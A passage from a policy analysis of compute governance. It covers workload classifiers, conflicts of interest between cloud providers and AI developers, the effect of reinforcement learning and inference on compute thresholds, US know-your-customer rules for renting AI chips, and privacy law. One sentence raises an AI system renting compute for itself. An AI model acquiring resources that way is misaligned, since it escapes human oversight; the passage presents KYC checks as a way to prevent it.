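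This is weaker support than it seems, because every labeled job was an AI training job. The classifiers learned to tell one model from another, while a regulator needs to know whether a customer is training a model at all. Weiss and colleagues also split their data by chip, apparently without keeping each job's chips together. Records from the same job could then appear in both the training and test data, which would make the classifiers look more accurate than they are. The cluster also had only 448 of these chips, which were Nvidia V100s, an older design.

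Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, address the regulator's question more directly. They separated training, deployment and non-AI work with 97% accuracy using only the power draw of a single H200 chip, measured with an external probe. Their result makes identifying workloads from power draw more believable, but the same accuracy may not hold for a cluster of 40,000 chips.

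Even a classifier with 95% accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 workloads, 10 of them reportable, and its classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would correctly flag 9 or 10 of the reportable workloads but also flag about 50 of the other 990, so more than four in five flags would be false. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

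Under one proposal, a provider would first list the hardware setups that could efficiently train a frontier model, and consider only the customers who use them. It would verify those customers' identities, ask what they are doing and use a classifier to check their answers. Staff would follow up on uncertain cases. Providers with similar hardware could also pool labeled data to build better classifiers.

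The first step probably helps most. If it left 20 workloads, 10 of them reportable, the same classifier would flag about 10, and only about one in 20 of those flags would be false. But a large cluster does not prove frontier training, since the leading labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Customers who want to avoid oversight can also disguise their workloads or split them among providers, though this usually makes the workloads less efficient.

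### When the provider has a stake in the developer

Cloud providers are hard to compare to banks when the provider and the developer are the same company, or when one has a large investment in the other. Heim and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such arrangements were common among leading developers. Google builds data centers for its own AI, while OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. Heim and colleagues warned that these companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting," because both sides gain from rapid progress.

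They would treat a company's internal use of compute like a customer's, so that a developer couldn't escape the rules by supplying its own compute. They also suggest whistleblower schemes, licenses for providers, direct inspections and limits on the closest partnerships, possibly through antitrust law. These measures could work, but they would remove much of the scheme's appeal, because the provider saves the government little work if government inspectors have to check its reports.

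By the end of 2025, this problem affected about half of the compute that the leading developers used. Epoch AI's central estimates put Google DeepMind at 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Meta's AI lab at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. These three developers account for 52% of the total for the five leading developers, and all three belong to companies with their own large data centers. The estimates are rough, and the range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

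The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, often rent from their own shareholders. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes large technology companies' growing but non-controlling stakes in both. Anthropic's filing for its November 2026 stock market listing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values the two stakes at more than $300 billion. These shares generally carry no votes, so neither Amazon nor Google can direct Anthropic, but both lose money if it does badly.

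Anthropic is also a very large customer. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. If Amazon or Google cut Anthropic off, they would damage their own investments in it and their future sales.

Cloud providers might also be too harsh on customers they compete with. Amazon and Google sell AI that competes with Anthropic's, so either could gain from delaying Anthropic's training runs or from seeing its confidential declarations. A regulator that relied on cloud providers would have to guard against both leniency and harshness.

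The case for using cloud providers as intermediaries is strongest when a developer rents from a company that has no stake in it. Most such developers are smaller than the leading labs, but they may also be the ones regulators learn the most about from a provider's records. Regulators already know the leading labs and can question them directly, but they may never have heard of a new customer that rents 40,000 chips.

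### Reinforcement learning and deployment

Thresholds on single training runs date from a time when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates that period to 2018–2023 and describes a large shift since then to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Newer models also don't always need more training compute. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI considered this an exception and expected growth to resume.

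Reinforcement learning still counts toward a threshold on cumulative training compute, such as the EU's, but providers will find it harder to recognize and measure than pre-training. It is harder to recognize because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it does in deployment. It is harder to measure because utilization is lower. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, but for reinforcement learning they give 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. At 10% utilization, the 38,000 H100s in the earlier example would take about 300 days to reach 10^26 operations, but a provider that assumed 34% would report the run after 90 days.

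As Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, these thresholds don't count compute used in deployment, although deployment took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts, so a model trained below the threshold might perform as well as one trained above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make the threshold approach fail, though it adds that the gains from many current techniques level off. It suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose later training helps them make good use of extra compute in deployment.

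But 10^24 operations take only about 380 H100s running for 90 days, which draw about half a megawatt. Many customers rent that much computing power, so the rule would no longer affect just a few large companies, and providers would again have to find a few reportable runs among many others.

Ansari argues that providers could also act as intermediaries for deployment, although they would have to handle huge numbers of small requests instead of a few long jobs. One alternative is to set a threshold on a customer's total compute for training and deployment. Providers could apply it using billing records, without a classifier, but they would still have to share data about developers that rent from several providers. The total would show how much AI work a company can do, but regulators would have to test its models to learn whether any are dangerous.

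## Know-your-customer rules for computing power

A cloud provider can only report or refuse a customer if it knows who the customer is. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to verify its customers' identities and find out who ultimately controls them. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending them to compute providers. Over the next three years, the US government drafted a version, abandoned it and then adopted a different one, and each version covered a different set of customers.

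### The gap in the chip controls

The US export controls on AI chips, which the government tightened in October 2023, applied to shipments. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies had no duty to check who was renting.

Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap without a ban, which some members of Congress had already proposed. They expected that under a ban, US cloud companies would lose market share while China built up its own capacity or found other suppliers. Their alternative relies on a difference between selling chips and renting them out. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department in December 2023, Heim and Egan point out that once a chip is abroad, the seller cannot see who ends up with it or what they use it for, and cannot take it back. A compute provider sells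 only time on its chips, so it can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time.

They therefore advised the government to let most Chinese customers keep renting computing power. The government would block large-scale compute only for organizations on the Entity List, whose members US exporters cannot supply without a license, and could restrict other customers if new models proved dangerous.

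Cutting off a customer stops further computing, but a developer that has finished training can copy the model's weights to its own servers. Cutting off access is therefore most useful during a training run, and the provider has to notice the run in time. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the compute threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

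### What the scheme takes from banking

US banks must check their customers' identities and identify beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes international standards for its members to put into law. It also lists countries that don't meet the standards and calls on members to apply extra checks to customers from those countries.

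Egan and Heim propose that compute providers do much the same for customers above a compute threshold. A provider would collect proof of incorporation, lists of directors and details of beneficial owners, and check them against government registers. It would ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. It would report customers that fit a high-risk profile, such as a company with strong ties to a country of concern or one asking for far more compute than leading models need. Requiring customers to be real legal entities could also stop an AI system from renting compute for itself.

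The threshold is meant to limit compliance costs. Financial institutions in the US spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, largely because banks have so many customers to check. Egan and Heim first suggested setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4. In their December comment, they supported the executive order's higher figure of 10^26 operations. They estimated that a training run that large would cost at least $350 million on rented H100s, so fewer than a dozen developers were training at that scale, and all of them could afford the paperwork.

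A provider's billing total can overstate a customer's largest training run. This matters little for identity checks, because a customer wrongly counted as crossing a KYC threshold only has to fill in some forms.

The history of banking also suggests how such a scheme could fail. US regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a tactic known as structuring. AI developers could divide their work among several providers in the same way. To catch them, Egan and Heim suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would reveal only the customers they share. Egan and Heim want the government to publish antitrust guidance first.

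They also recommended a new AI unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme and, in time, an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force. They thought that the US could start alone because it had most of the large cloud companies, but that customers might eventually leave if other countries did not follow.

### The 2024 proposal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, the same month that Egan and Heim published their paper. The order required developers to report large training runs and the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers. Under those rules, providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that foreign resellers checked their own customers.

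Commerce combined this with President Trump's January 2021 order, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers to catch hackers. The result was a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compares the rule's identity checks to those Congress imposed on banks after the September 11 attacks.

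Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign person who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. When a foreign customer trained a large model, the provider would have had to report the customer's details and the existence of the training run.

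This covered far more services than Egan and Heim's scheme would, including free trials and services that need no AI chips, such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. But it did not require providers to verify a wholly American company training a frontier model, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold would apply to both American and foreign developers.

The schemes differ because they were meant to catch different users. A hacker needs a few cheap servers for a short time, so any compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would also exempt the hacker. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, so a government looking for frontier developers has no reason to check everyone else. Egan and Heim had suggested combining the two schemes, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough checks for those above the threshold.

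BIS counted US resellers as providers, because the company that owns the servers may not know who the reseller's customers are. A US provider would have had to drop any foreign reseller that failed to run proper checks. But BIS left out foreign subsidiaries of US providers, after companies argued that including them would exceed the president's order. A US cloud company might therefore have avoided the rule by having an overseas subsidiary sign the contract, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller. A drafter has to know which legal entity customers deal with to see this problem.

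BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide partly because the upper estimate includes every US telecommunications reseller, most of which probably do not resell cloud services. BIS also assumed that each firm would open only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking, at about $39 each. But it noted that four large companies dominate the market. If one of them opened 100,000 such accounts a year, it would spend $3.9 million on those checks.

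Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The rule was still a proposal that March, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and no final version appears to have followed. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports and the obligations on foreign resellers, but it left Trump's own 2021 order in place, so a president could still revive the identity checks.

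In May 2025 Commerce also announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of Biden-era chip controls. This would leave no US export control on renting out chips, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. Kharon, a risk-analytics company, reported that Commerce did warn providers that they might need a license if they knew a Chinese company's AI work was linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a requirement that depends on what providers know is still weak if they don't have to ask customers about their work.

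### Remote access in Congress and at Commerce

On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would address this legal problem by letting BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize violations.

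Under the bill, customer bans and identity checks would take effect only if BIS wrote rules imposing them. BIS could do so only where use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee and had not passed it by mid-November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

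The Senate's version covers only infrastructure as a service. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this would miss a company that trains its model on a managed platform, where the provider also runs much of the software. Both services can use identical chips, so a customer could avoid the law by buying a different service from the same provider.

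A third bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It might help a provider that wants to report a customer, but it would do little about providers that prefer not to check for misuse.

In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, Commerce's BIS (2026) issued an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Overseas data centers that serve these companies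 must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Unlike the 2024 proposal, which applied to US cloud companies, the new rule applies to the use of controlled chips. It can therefore cover a Malaysian provider with no American owner if the provider's chips fall under US export controls. But BIS describes the target as data centers in third countries, so the rule may not cover a Chinese company renting from a data center inside the US, though the House bill could.

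| Measure | Customers covered | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Anyone above a frontier compute threshold | Verify identity, monitor usage, report high-risk customers | Proposal |
| 2024 BIS proposal | All foreign customers of US providers | Verify identity, report large training runs | Apparently never finalized |
| House bill | Foreign users of controlled items | Nothing until BIS writes rules | Awaiting Senate action |
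| 2026 BIS rule | Companies based in Macau or arms-embargoed countries, or with a parent there | Identify end users, obtain licenses | In force |

The November rule goes further than Heim and Egan recommended in 2023, when they opposed restrictions on whole countries. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the Select Committee on the CCP quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcoming the rule as an important step.

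Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities are also investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. A KYC rule could reveal its Chinese customers, but finding missing servers takes physical inspections, which US agents carried out with the Singapore police in 2025. The November rule tries to address both problems by regulating remote access and requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-based companies.

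*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, a distinction similar to the one the US has just changed. Under the draft, a foreign customer could use a Chinese model remotely even if the developer could not freely install it on servers abroad. Heim and Egan's argument about chips may explain the exception, because a developer that keeps its model at home can still cut off foreign users.

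### Would customers leave?

Heim and Egan acknowledge that strict US rules could send AI developers to providers in other countries. US cloud companies might also transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. Data-protection laws and faster responses from nearby servers would keep some customers where they are, but probably not forever.

The *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended against controls on US companies that rent compute to Chinese customers. CSET was more worried about Chinese cloud companies' data centers outside China, which it thought the October 2023 chip controls had already dealt with.

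A rule that applies to US-controlled chips, whichever provider runs them, is harder to avoid by switching providers. Customers would need a provider with enough chips outside US control, so the number who leave depends less on the cloud market than on the quality and supply of Chinese chips. Those chips still seem to be well behind, judging by the small capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. But one site is weak evidence of China's total supply, and a stricter rule gives Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic chips.

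### Cost and weak identity checks

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC requirements costly, hard on small businesses and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale." These criticisms apply much more strongly to the 2024 proposal than to a rule for frontier developers. A $39 check could cost more than a small customer pays in a month, while a $100,000 investigation of a customer planning a $350 million training run would add about 0.03% to the run's cost.

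Identity checks are also likely to work better on large customers. Some companies told BIS that hackers would get around any checks, and BIS decided not to require national identification numbers because it considered that too burdensome. But a customer who wants tens of thousands of chips can't easily sign up with a stolen credit card. Heim and Egan reported in 2023 that renting more than 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider.

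At this scale, the more plausible deception is a real company acting for someone else, so who the customer's beneficial owners are and whether it sublets its computing power matter more than whether the name on the contract is genuine. Shell companies have caused trouble for bank regulators too, but there are so few large compute customers that officials could investigate suspicious ones individually.

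Reports on AI training are harder to get right than identity checks. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the i2Coalition, an industry group, asked BIS to let providers rely on customers' own statements about their models. This would be cheap, but it would bring back self-reporting unless providers also checked the statements against the customers' bills.

### Privacy and the Constitution

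How far a KYC rule intrudes on privacy depends on which information it uses:

| Information | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity records | Provider, though often unverified | Refusing prohibited customers |
| Usage totals | Provider, for billing | Applying a compute threshold |
| Code, data and models | Customer | Checking what the customer trained |

Egan and Heim's scheme needs only the customer's identity and usage. They warn that demanding more would provoke a backlash from the industry, and cite the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple to illustrate the tension between security and privacy. The November rule also seems to need only identity and usage, since it depends on where a customer is based and whether it receives "significant" compute. A ban on a particular purpose, such as military intelligence, is harder to enforce because the provider must either see the customer's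 work or trust the customer's description of it.

Lu (2025), in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*, raises a constitutional objection to compelled access to encrypted user data. The objection is most relevant to the last row of the table. It would apply directly to a rule that made providers break into a customer's encrypted workload, but a rule that required a verified name and a monthly total would largely avoid it.

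US courts have given business records less protection than private papers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in records that his banks kept under the Bank Secrecy Act. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a phone company's records of a customer's movements over time. A cloud customer might make an argument like Carpenter's about second-by-second records of chip activity, which can reveal much more about its work than a monthly usage total.
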